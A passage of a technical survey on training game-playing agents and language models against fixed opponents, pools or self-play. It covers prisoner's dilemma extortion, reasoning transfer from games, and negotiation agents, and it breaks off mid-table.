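Two ordinary learners that train together on a prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting. Advantage Alignment avoided this by changing the learning rule. Other researchers have kept ordinary learning and changed the opponents. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) optimised strategies against a pool of more than 170 scripts.

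### Evolving a strategy against 170 scripts

The scripts came from the Axelrod library, a free software collection that includes tit-for-tat, past tournament winners and strategies from scientific papers. Players got 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0.

Harper and colleagues trained several kinds of strategy. One was a lookup table with a fixed move for each of 64 situations, defined by the opponent's first two moves, its last two moves and the player's own last two. Others were small neural networks and finite state machines, which switch between a fixed number of internal states. Most of the training was evolutionary, so it selected whole strategies and did not reward single moves. By default, it ran for 500 generations of 40 candidates, each of which played the opponents in the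 pool many times. The ten best candidates survived each generation, and altered and recombined versions of them filled the other places.

The researchers then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match. Trained strategies took the top 11 places. The lookup table came first with an average of 2.955 points per round. The best strategy designed by people, DBS, which analyses its opponent's behaviour during the match, came twelfth with 2.857, and tit-for-tat never won a tournament.

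The lookup table outscored only about 48 of its 175 opponents. A constant defector outscored about 162 of them but did not reach the top 15 on total points, because it earned little in most matches. The trained strategies never defected first, retaliated quickly and took advantage of weak opponents. None learned extortion, possibly because several scripts in the pool retaliate harshly.

The tournament mostly tested the strategies against opponents they had trained against. Harper and colleagues trained most of the strategies on an earlier version of the library that lacked DBS and several other scripts, so a few tournament opponents were new to them. The paper does not give a separate average for those opponents, and a few matches out of 175 have little effect on the total.

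A second tournament gave clearer evidence of overfitting. Each move had a 5% chance of being flipped, so familiar opponents behaved in unfamiliar ways.

| Strategy | Standard score | Standard rank | Score with noise | Rank with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, trained without noise | 2.955 | 1 | Not in top 15 | Not in top 15 |
| 16-state machine, trained without noise | 2.952 | 3 | 2.375 | 10 |
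| 16-state machine, trained with noise | 2.919 | 5 | 2.515 | 3 |
| DBS, designed by people | 2.857 | 12 | 2.573 | 1 |

The lookup table depended on the exact sequence of recent moves, which a single flipped move can change. Training with noise lowered the 16-state machine's standard score by 0.033 and raised its noisy score by 0.140. Training against a pool of 170 opponents had not prepared the strategies for a kind of variation the pool lacked.

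### Half the games against another learner

Harper and colleagues' scripts never learned. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, a Google study, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) had each learning agent play half of its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated script.

A script consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Tit-for-tat is one such script, with every probability set to 0 or 1. In training, each probability was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A game lasted 100 rounds, and the agent was not told what kind of opponent it had. Its network kept a memory of the whole game, so the agent could work this out from the moves.

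Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point and mutual defection earned 0. A lone defector got 2 and the other player lost 1. Cooperating thus lowered a player's own score by 1 point and raised the other player's by 2. Against a script that responds only to the agent's last move, the agent gains from cooperating only if this raises the script's chance of cooperating in the next round by more than 50 percentage points. With randomly drawn probabilities, one such script in eight reacts this strongly. Defection is the best response to the rest, so the agent gains by finding out which kind it faces.

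Weis and colleagues used two learning methods. The first was A2C, a standard algorithm in which a network learns which moves to make and how many points to expect. The second, predictive policy improvement (PPI), is their own and repeats three steps.

1. A network learns to predict how games unfold, including the agent's own moves.
2. Before each move, the program uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then makes the moves with better simulated results somewhat more likely. The formula is like the one that kept Diplomacy agents close to human play, except that it keeps the agent close to its own earlier behaviour.
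3. The network trains again on all the games so far, including 20,000 new ones.

Agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with other learners. The researchers then changed one feature of the training at a time.

| Training | What learners did with each other |
|---|---|
| Learners and scripts, without labels | Cooperated |
| Learners and scripts, with the opponent's identity revealed | Defected |
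| Another learner only | Defected |

The second row shows that variety alone was not enough. These agents met the same mixture of opponents, but at the start of each game they received either the script's five numbers or a signal that the opponent was another learner. They could then choose a response to a script immediately and treat games against learners as a separate problem, the same as ordinary training against one other learner, which had led to defection before.

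The test in the third row also changed the PPI agents' starting data. These agents normally started with a network that had learned from 200,000 games between random scripts. For this test, the researchers replaced those games with random sequences of moves, so the agents lost their early experience of scripts as well as their later practice. The A2C agents had no preliminary training and also ended up defecting, so the change in starting data is unlikely to explain the result.

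### How extortion works

Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to extortion. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can impose a fixed relation between the two long-run scores, whatever the other player does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extorter can enforce

extorter's score − 1 = χ × (other player's score − 1)

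The 1 is what each player earns when both defect, and χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, the extorter's payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the other player's does.

The extorter needs to remember only the previous round. Its probabilities of cooperating also depend on a number φ, which must be above 0 and at most 1/(4χ + 1). For χ = 3, the upper limit is 1/13, and Press and Dyson use half of that, 1/26.

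| Previous round | Probability that the extorter cooperates | With χ = 3 and φ = 1/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 − 2φ(χ − 1) | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1 − φ(4χ + 1) | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | φ(χ + 4) | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the other player always cooperates, and let v be the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates too. The extorter cooperates again after 11/13 of those rounds and after 7/26 of the others, so in the long run

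v = (11/13)v + (7/26)(1 − v)

This gives v = 7/11. The extorter earns 3 points in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the other 4/11, for an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The cooperator earns 3 in 7/11 of the rounds and nothing in the rest, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains above 1 are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one.

The same four probabilities give the following long-run scores against other players.

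| Other player | Extorter's score | Other player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Tosses a coin | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Plays the same extortion strategy | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation is the best response to this extorter, even though it earns much less than the 3 points each that two cooperators would get. Tit-for-tat does no better than constant defection, because it retaliates until both players defect permanently.

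An opponent that only tries to raise its own score will therefore tend to give in. Press and Dyson simulated this with an extortion factor of 5. The opponent repeatedly made small changes that increased its score, and in every run the extorter reached its maximum of 3.94 while the opponent ended with 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

Refusing to cooperate can still make sense if the extorter is learning too. Both players lose points when one refuses, so the extorter may come to offer better terms. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such unbending strategies can lead to fairness and cooperation. If the extorter's strategy never changes, a player who refuses only loses points.

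People sometimes give in to extortion as well. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than a generous strategy. More than half of the extorting programs had a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

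### From variety to cooperation

Weis and colleagues propose that training against varied opponents teaches agents to adapt during a game, that adapting makes them vulnerable to extortion, and that two agents trying to extort each other end up cooperating. They ran a separate experiment for each of these steps.

For the first, they trained a PPI agent only against random scripts and then tested it on particular ones. During each game, the agent found the best response to the script and switched to it. Its network's weights stayed fixed throughout, so it adapted only through its memory of earlier rounds. This is called in-context learning, and language models do something similar when they use earlier text in a prompt.

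For the second link, the researchers froze this agent and trained a new one only against it. The frozen agent adjusted its moves to earn more, much like the score-raising player in Press and Dyson's simulation, but it did so within a single game. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent, cooperating just enough to keep it cooperating while taking a larger share of the points.

With PPI, the extorter earned about 0.9 points per round, slightly less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With A2C, it earned about 1.25 against a frozen A2C agent. The A2C extorter played irregularly, so the researchers think it had found a complicated weakness in that particular opponent. The PPI result is therefore better evidence of extortion, although the extorter earned more with A2C.

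In the experiment on the third link, two extorters trained against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating, so both cooperated more as a game went on, and training reinforced this. The PPI agents learned to cooperate. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later went back to defecting.

This last step would fail if the extorters could not adapt. Suppose two players both enforce a factor of 3. Each player's gain above mutual defection must then be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Two copies of Press and Dyson's extorter therefore end up defecting forever. Mutual extortion can produce cooperation only between players that also respond to each other's incentives. Games against scripts may help preserve the ability to adapt, since an agent that stopped adapting would lose points in half of its training games.

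Weis and colleagues also looked at agents partway through training on the full mixture. In games between learners, the players tried to extort each other at first, then cooperated more. Against scripts that did not behave like tit-for-tat, the agents mostly defected. These results fit the proposed explanation, although the order of events within a game does not prove that extortion caused the cooperation.

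The explanation also connects this method to earlier work on opponent shaping. In M-FOS and ShapeLLM, one player shapes an opponent that updates its policy between games. Here, each agent adapts to its opponent during a game and also learns, through training over many games, to influence how the opponent adapts. Unlike Advantage Alignment, the method does not need the other player's rewards.

### What the small networks leave open

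The agents used small recurrent networks, which carry a memory of 128 numbers from one round to the next, and they played only one game with one set of payoffs. Weis and colleagues suggest that the method should scale to language models because these already learn in context and train on varied text, but their experiments do not test this. They also prove that PPI training has at least one stable point under certain mathematical assumptions, but not that training will reach it or that agents will cooperate there.

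The tests with outsiders were limited too. The particular scripts in the first experiment belonged to the same five-number family as the training scripts. The researchers did not test the finished cooperators in cross-play or train a new attacker against them. Entering the cooperators in the Axelrod tournament would also test them against scripts that remember more than one round.

Some evidence suggests that language models do not always give in to extortion. *SODE* (2026) had language models play against an extorter and a generous opponent. Against the extorter, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, ended up close to mutual defection. Models trained mainly to follow instructions had more varied results, and Llama models tended to cooperate more with the extorter than with the generous player. None of these models had trained on a pool like Weis and colleagues',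 so the results do not contradict the proposed explanation, but they show that the ability to learn from a prompt does not by itself make a model easy to extort.

### MAGE: one opponent or several

In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to adapt over three games against the same opponent. After each game, the model wrote a reflection on its mistakes, which became part of its prompt for the next game. Like the agents in the Google study, it was not told which opponent it had.

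Training rewarded improvement from one game to the next. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the results of the three games, the rewards add up to

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

Without discounting, only the last result counts, so losing early games does no harm if the model learns something useful from them. But the researchers discounted later games, which gave the earlier ones some weight.

The pool for tic-tac-toe contained players that moved at random, players with preferred patterns, and programs that, like KataGo, searched ahead using Monte Carlo tree search. The pool for Kuhn poker, a three-card game, contained conservative, aggressive and intermediate players. All the opponents were fixed, as in fictitious co-play, but the model played a whole series against the same one and could use what it had learned from earlier games.

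The researchers also trained a tic-tac-toe model against a single fixed opponent, the search program MCTS-100. It did slightly better against MCTS-100 than the pool-trained model, which had also practised against that program. The pool-trained model was sooner to reach a 100% success rate against MCTS-1000, a stronger program not used in training. Success against MCTS-1000 meant a draw, since winning was almost impossible.

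This is the expected trade-off between specialising and generalising, but the evidence for it is modest. The paper gives no figures for the single-opponent version, and MCTS-1000 is a stronger player of the same kind as one of the training opponents, so it is not very different from them. The paper's main measure, the chance of succeeding at least once in the games so far, also makes learning look faster than it may have been. On this measure, the pool-trained model's rate against MCTS-1000 rose from 81.2% to 100%, but a model that drew 81.2% of its games and learned nothing between them would still have drawn at least once in 99.3% of three-game series.

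The mix of opponents in the pool also mattered. A model trained half the time on search programs and half on the simpler players succeeded 67.2% of the time against MCTS-100, while one trained on a pool with more of the patterned players succeeded 57.8% of the time. The training algorithm, like GRPO, compares results within groups, and the makeup of these groups made an even larger difference. Success fell from 67.2% to 54.7% when the groups mixed different kinds of opponent, probably because a win over a random player then looked better than a draw with a strong one, even if the model had played worse against the random player.

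The poker results showed little about the value of training against a pool, because the model did almost as well without the additional training. It reached 65.6% against the training opponents with that training, which the researchers describe as the theoretical limit, and 64.8% without it. Against a held-out player close to equilibrium, the trained model reached 50.8%, which was also the limit.

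*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) found a less even result with a held-out opponent. It trained a language model against six types of opponent, the most advanced of which modelled how another agent learns, and kept a seventh, which reasoned one level further, for testing. Training improved play against the six familiar types, though some results were weak or worse than before. How well the improvement carried over to the seventh type depended on which of the game's two roles the model had.

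### From Player to Master: a trained note-taker

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, kept the player model frozen and trained a second model to write notes for it. After each game, this memory model uses the game record and its previous notes to update its theories about the opponent and the evidence for them. It also writes instructions for the next game, and the player receives only these instructions. Training rewards each set of notes according to the result of the following game.

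The memory model, the player and the opponents all used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The opponents differed in the written strategies they followed. One strategy for rock-paper-scissors was to counter the other player's last move if it had won, and otherwise to repeat one's own last move. Experienced players wrote the first strategies, a language model produced variations, and people checked that the opponents followed their strategies.

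Rock-paper-scissors had 32 training strategies and 32 held-out ones, and Limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker, had 45 training strategies and 9 held-out ones. The held-out strategies had different triggers or combined several rules, so they were not just reworded training strategies. The table shows average scores over five consecutive games against held-out opponents. A game of rock-paper-scissors had six rounds, and the score is rounds won minus rounds lost. The poker score is in chips, and each hand was played twice so that both players had the same cards.

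| What the frozen player received | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full record of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| Notes from the untrained memory model | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| The opponent's actual strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| A counter-strategy written by people | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Notes from the trained memory model | 3.28 | 2.03 |

The trained notes helped the player much more than a description of the opponent's actual strategy did. The player evidently had trouble turning a correct description into good moves, so part of the improvement probably came from learning to write instructions the player could follow. This skill was not specific to one player, since the same notes also helped a much larger frozen model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scored 3.27 and 1.31 with them and 0.44 and −1.46 without them.

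Cai and colleagues also changed the opponent after five games without clearing the player's notes. In rock-paper-scissors, the player averaged 2.56 over the next five games, compared with 3.28 when it started with no notes. In poker, it averaged 3.26, compared with 2.03 when it started with no notes. Notes about one poker player seem to have helped against another, while notes about a particular pattern in rock-paper-scissors seem to have hurt the player's results against the new opponent.

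Opponents that changed more often were harder to handle. The average fell to 1.21 when the poker opponent changed every two games, and it was 1.25 against an opponent that kept its own notes, written by DeepSeek-V3.2. The player's notes could become outdated if an opponent reversed its behaviour after the player had committed to a counter-strategy.

These are better held-out tests than Harper and colleagues' or Weis and colleagues', because the researchers separated the two sets of strategies by how they worked. But one language model played all the opponents, and the researchers designed the strategies to have weaknesses a player could discover. They did not train a memory model against a single opponent for comparison, so the scores do not show how much the pool's variety contributed. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit the finished agent's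 willingness to adapt, which is how Weis and colleagues' extorters gained.

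## Self-play or a fixed opponent for teaching language models to reason through games

Practice at games might also make a language model better at other kinds of reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three simple games and tested them on mathematics and science questions. Models trained through self-play did much better than models trained against a fixed opponent. The researchers concluded that the latter had exploited their opponents' weaknesses and gained little general skill, but the win rates they cite do not show exploitation.

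### Three games and eight benchmarks

The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game in which two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, bricks and gold, which they value differently. The reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. One network played both sides, and its prompt specified which player it was. Before each move, the model wrote out its reasoning.

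The main test used Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Six of the eight benchmarks were sets of math problems. The other two were GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model | 39.7% |
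| Self-play in Kuhn poker only | 43.4% |
| Self-play in all three games | 44.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems | 46.0% |

Self-play in the three games came within 1.5 points of training on mathematics. The result was consistent across three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Only the untrained model had worked examples in its prompt, so the comparison probably doesn't exaggerate the gain from training.

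Models that had already received further training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested SPIRAL on a different set of seven benchmarks, and it scored 63.8%, compared with 60.7% for the standard Qwen3-4B. Some of the base model's large gain may therefore come from abilities that other kinds of fine-tuning also bring out.

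### A separate baseline for each role

Self-play rewards can be a poor measure of reasoning when one seat has an advantage. Late in SPIRAL's training, the first player won 62.4% of self-play games and the second won 37.6%. The first player's average reward was therefore 0.624 − 0.376 = 0.248, and the second player's was −0.248. Training directly on these rewards would, on average, reinforce what the model wrote in the first seat and discourage what it wrote in the second, regardless of how well it reasoned.

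The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, the reward the player could have expected. A single baseline for both seats would not help here, because the two players' rewards always cancel out and their average is 0. Liu and colleagues instead keep a running average b for each game and seat. After a game with reward R, they update it to

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

and use the advantage R − b to train the model. With baselines of 0.248 and −0.248, the advantages are as follows.

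| Seat | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Win | 1 | 0.752 |
| First | Loss | −1 | −1.248 |
| Second | Win | 1 | 1.248 |
| Second | Loss | −1 | −0.752 |

A win from the weaker seat now counts for more, and the average advantage in each seat is zero.

Without these baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until the model answered with little more than a move such as "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. The paper attributes this collapse to unstable updates, and different passages place it at about step 100, 150 or 200. The reward probably did little to prevent the collapse, since a model can win simple games without writing out its reasoning.

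Self-play alone was therefore not enough to improve reasoning. Yuan and colleagues, who add the cooperative game Hanabi to tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, also use a separate baseline for each role. They credit each move only with the rewards that follow it.

### Playing itself, Gemini, Mistral or a random player

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against three fixed opponents: a player that moved at random, Mistral-Small-3, and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player collapsed. After training on Kuhn poker alone, the benchmark averages for the others were as follows.

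| Training opponent | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No training | 34.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4% |
| The learner itself | 43.4% |

The ten-point gap between self-play and training against Gemini is the paper's best evidence that the opponent matters. Liu and colleagues explain the gap by the learners' win rates during training.

| Training step | Gemini-trained learner against Gemini | Self-play learner against its version from 16 steps earlier |
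|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The win rate against Gemini would rise whether the learner was exploiting a static opponent or simply getting better at the game. The researchers interpret the rise as exploitation, and the steady win rate in self-play as a sign that the challenge kept growing.

In another result from the same paper, the model trained by self-play on all three games won 12.5% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash at the start of training and 67.4% at the end. It had not trained against Gemini, so it could not have learned that model's particular weaknesses. Many of the paper's win rates are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that they come from small numbers of games. A separate test in the paper found a smaller rise, from 18.2% to 47.1%, but supports the same conclusion.

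The steady 50% win rate in self-play is no more informative. It hid a sharp decline in Territory Paint Wars, and it could hide rapid improvement in SPIRAL, where the learner plays a version of itself from only 16 steps earlier. SPIRAL's three self-play figures average 51.6%. If that small edge accumulated as Elo ratings assume, the model at step 384 would beat the starting model more than 80% of the time. But a learner that cycles through strategies could produce the same figures without improving overall.

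A direct test of exploitation would pit the Gemini-trained learner against opponents it had not met. *Beyond Successful Play* reports such results for a model trained by reinforcement learning in a hide-and-seek game. In matches of 50 rounds, each worth 1 point or −1, the model averaged 38.3 points as the seeker against a script that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, 1.0 against an opponent that models how others learn, and −8.6 against GPT-5.4. Exploitation would produce this pattern, but the model did not take the same test before training, so it is unclear how much of the pattern was new.

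The poor benchmark results after training against Gemini may also have a simpler explanation. At step 16, the learner had lost every recorded game. When every game earns −1, the baseline moves towards −1 and the advantages shrink towards 0, so the learner gets little information about which moves were better. In self-play, the learner can win from the first game because its opponent is a copy of itself. Attackers trained against KataGo avoided the problem by starting against weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. A similar series of frozen opponents might close some of the gap in SPIRAL without self-play. Safety training involves the same choice, since a model can learn to resist harmful requests from a fixed attacker or from one that trains alongside it.

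### What carried over from the games

Results on larger versions of the games are better evidence that self-play taught general skills. The table compares win rates for the untrained model, a model trained to imitate a larger model's games, and the self-play model.

| Game not used in training | Untrained | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe on a 5 × 5 board | 5.5% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
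| Kuhn poker with five cards | 21.9% | 28.6% | 50.1% |
| Negotiation with eight resources | 5.5% | 8.7% | 31.0% |

The self-play model must have learned more than fixed sequences of moves for the original games. However, this comparison is with imitation learning, so it does not show whether reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent would have taught the same skills.

Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to look for patterns in the model's reasoning. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the winning poker games they analysed and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, perhaps because fewer mathematics problems call for it. Similar frequencies do not prove that a habit came from the games. Researchers would need the same counts for models trained against Gemini and Mistral to connect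 such habits to the choice of opponent.

*Stratagem* (2026) raises the concern that rewarding a model for winning, against any opponent, reinforces habits that help only in the game as well as those that are useful elsewhere. For example, a model can win at poker by learning that a king beats a queen or by listing the possible cases and calculating their value, but only the second habit is useful in mathematics. *Stratagem* therefore gives extra weight to games in which the model's reasoning is less specific to the game.

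### GIFT's two fixed opponents

In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared two fixed opponents and found a large difference between them. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on tic-tac-toe against either Gemini-2.5-Flash or Qwen3-14B, then tested both versions in 100 games against Gemini-2.5-Flash. The general score is the average of two multi-subject tests, a sentence-writing test and a test of social reasoning.

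| Training opponent | Wins against Gemini-2.5-Flash | General score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 21.7% | 17.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 46% | 29.6% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 35.0% | 22.4% |

The 21.7% is calculated from the four separate scores. The paper prints 27.1%, which does not match them.

The model trained against Gemini won 29 percentage points less often against Gemini than the model that had never played it, the opposite of what we would expect if learners mainly exploited their training opponents. Lyu and colleagues think that training against Qwen3-14B produced more robust strategies because Qwen3-14B was the stronger player, and it did win 66% of its own tic-tac-toe games against Gemini. Each model played 100 test games, so chance in those games is unlikely to explain the gap, but results might also vary between training runs. Similarly, in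 the card game Big 2, agents trained only against a script did worse against that script than self-play agents did.

In Who's the Spy, the opponent mattered less. In this game, four players each describe a secret word, and three try to identify the player whose word is different. Training against Gemini led to a 38% success rate and a general score of 36.1%, compared with 33% and 35.3% after training against Qwen3-14B.

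Lyu and colleagues conclude that the opponent mainly affects performance in the training game and has little effect on general benchmarks. The results for Who's the Spy fit this conclusion better than those for tic-tac-toe, where the general scores differed by 5.4 points. Most of that difference came from the social reasoning test and one of the multi-subject tests. The untrained model scored 27.6% on the social reasoning test, which is below chance for questions with three choices. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to answer in the required form.

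GIFT and SPIRAL compare different things, so their results do not directly contradict each other. SPIRAL compared self-play with fixed opponents, using a base model, Kuhn poker and mostly mathematical tests. GIFT compared one fixed opponent with another, using a smaller model that could already follow instructions and mostly non-mathematical tests. GIFT had no self-play version, so it cannot show whether self-play would have done better than Qwen3-14B.

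GIFT shows that training against a fixed opponent can improve scores outside the game. After tic-tac-toe training against Qwen3-14B, a larger model with 7 billion parameters also improved on the general tests, from 53.4% to 56.3%, but its mathematics score fell from 54.6% to 49.8%. Neither study used a mixed pool of fixed opponents like the one in MAGE.

### A growing pool and five held-out opponents

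The clearest evidence of overfitting comes from *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which tested strategies against both familiar and held-out opponents. It used language models to write strategies for a simulated game of capture the flag at sea, with three boats on each side. The language model repeatedly rewrote a Python program of 500 to 1,700 lines, and the system kept the versions that played well. The model itself did not learn during this process.

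The researchers' system, FAMOU, changed the opponents as the programs improved:

- It added each new best program to the pool of opponents, so later programs had to beat earlier winners as well as the original scripts.
- It doubled the weight of the opponent that the current best program beat least often.
- It checked promising programs in 20 games against each opponent, because scores from three games had almost no correlation with scores from longer tests.

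Two other systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, used a fixed set of opponents. All three systems began with the same four hand-written strategies and ran for 400 rounds of rewriting. The final test used ten scripted opponents, five from the search and five held out. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

| System | Language model | Familiar opponents | Held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
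| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against familiar opponents but won only a little more than half as often as FAMOU against held-out ones. Testing only against familiar opponents would have ranked the two systems in the wrong order. The size of the drop in win rate from familiar to held-out opponents can also be misleading. With Gemini, FAMOU's win rate fell by 24.6 points and ShinkaEvolve's by 18.8, but FAMOU was much stronger against both groups.

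The growing pool was only one of several differences between the systems. When Li and colleagues removed it from FAMOU, a combined score for wins and margins fell from 0.521 to 0.450. When they kept the pool and removed only the longer tests, the score fell to 0.385. Each version ran only once, and the drop from removing the pool was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). Some of FAMOU's advantage may therefore come from measuring programs more accurately. FAMOU also used more computation than its rivals, since the comparison equalised only the number of rounds.

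A strategy from FAMOU also did well in an outside competition, placing first in matches on physical hardware and third in simulation.

### Changing the games instead of the opponent

Self-play can also run out of useful challenges. Once both players are good at tic-tac-toe, they usually draw, and playing a better copy of the model cannot make the game harder. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in four models trained on SPIRAL's three games. Draws rose from 7–13% of games early in training to 25–31% at the end.

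GameSmith keeps self-play but adds 26 games to SPIRAL's three, with 336 variants in all. Some variants change only how the game looks in text, while others change its rules or size. A language model writes the rules and code for each new game inside a fixed template that controls the rewards and hidden information. A second model writes its own version from the same description, and the system rejects the game if the two versions produce different results.

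Qwen3-4B-Base first imitated a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing both sides, and then trained by self-play. The imitation stage used the same amount of text for both sets of games. The table shows the smaller model's average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks, where it began at 45.5%.

| Games | After imitation | After self-play, SPIRAL's baseline | After self-play, new baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
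| SPIRAL's three | 60.6% | 62.5% | Not tested |
| GameSmith's collection | 62.5% | 62.7% | 64.9% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, which added 17.0 points with GameSmith's games, while self-play with the new baseline added only 2.4. During imitation, training on more families of games helped even when the number of recorded games was held constant. The average score rose from 59.1% with 4 families to 63.5% with 23. When the researchers removed the larger model's reasoning and kept only its moves for the model to imitate, the score fell to 28.8%.

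SPIRAL's baseline worked poorly on the larger collection. It keeps a separate average for each variant and seat, but the model plays most variants too few times for those averages to be reliable. In GameSmith, the model plays five games of each sampled variant. The baseline for each game is halfway between the average result of the other four from the same seat and a prediction based on the rules, size and seat, which is fitted to results from earlier in training. GameSmith also adjusts for how good the player's position is at each move.

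The researchers also tested the models against Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 54 held-out game variants. The model trained on GameSmith's games won 42.5% of best-of-three series, compared with 33.5% for the one trained on SPIRAL's games. But it was ahead before self-play, at 39.7% to 26.7%, so self-play did not create its advantage.

The models learned something from varied environments that they did not learn from practice in a few fixed settings. Similarly, Overcooked agents trained in many kitchens worked better with unfamiliar partners. But GameSmith did not compare self-play with training against a fixed opponent, so it doesn't show whether a fixed opponent would teach more if the games were equally varied.

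## Negotiating language models trained against one partner and tested with another

An agent that negotiates in words can overfit by learning what its training partner tends to accept instead of how to bargain. Several studies have therefore tested trained negotiators against people or unfamiliar language models.

### Haggling with a frozen imitation of people

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) has two players divide a few books, hats and balls by chatting. The whole collection is worth 10 points to each player, but they value the items differently and cannot see each other's values. At the end, each player records who gets what. If their records differ, or if they give up, both score 0.

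The Facebook researchers collected 5,808 of these conversations between people and trained a network to imitate them. They then improved a copy of the network by reinforcement learning, with the original, kept frozen, as its partner. When they updated both networks, the messages drifted away from human language. The reward depends only on the final split, so it doesn't penalize two learners for using words differently from people, as long as they understand each other. A frozen imitator responds sensibly only to messages like those it learned from, which keeps the learner close to English. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they also trained the agent once on human conversations, much as the Diplomacy researchers later kept self-play close to human play.

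Some agents also planned during the conversation by simulating how it might continue after each of ten possible messages, then sending the message with the best average result. The table shows each agent's score and how often it reached a deal on sets of items not used in training.

| Agent | Score with frozen imitator | Deals | Score with people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
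| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation and planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score with the training partner by 1.7 points and lowered the score with people by 0.4. The small drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the gain carried over to people. When the agent did reach a deal with a person, it averaged 6.4 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitator, so it got slightly better terms but failed to reach a deal too often.

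The agent tended to repeat the same demand in different words. This worked better on the imitator than on people, who often chose to score nothing rather than give in to an opponent that would not compromise. The agent had learned how far it could push the imitator, which was less willing than people to walk away.

### Self-play with three goals

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to this game with GPT-3.5, a model that was already fluent in English. If X is a player's own points and Y is the other player's, they set the reward to

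X + λY

With λ = 0, each player is rewarded only for its own points, as in the original game. The game is fully cooperative with λ = 1 and zero-sum with λ = −1.

Two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the conversations that scored above average, then repeated the process up to ten times. They also had crowd workers play 1,175 games with versions from different stages of training. The last column gives the best score with people at any stage.

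| Goal | Self-play, before | Self-play, after | With people, before | With people, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
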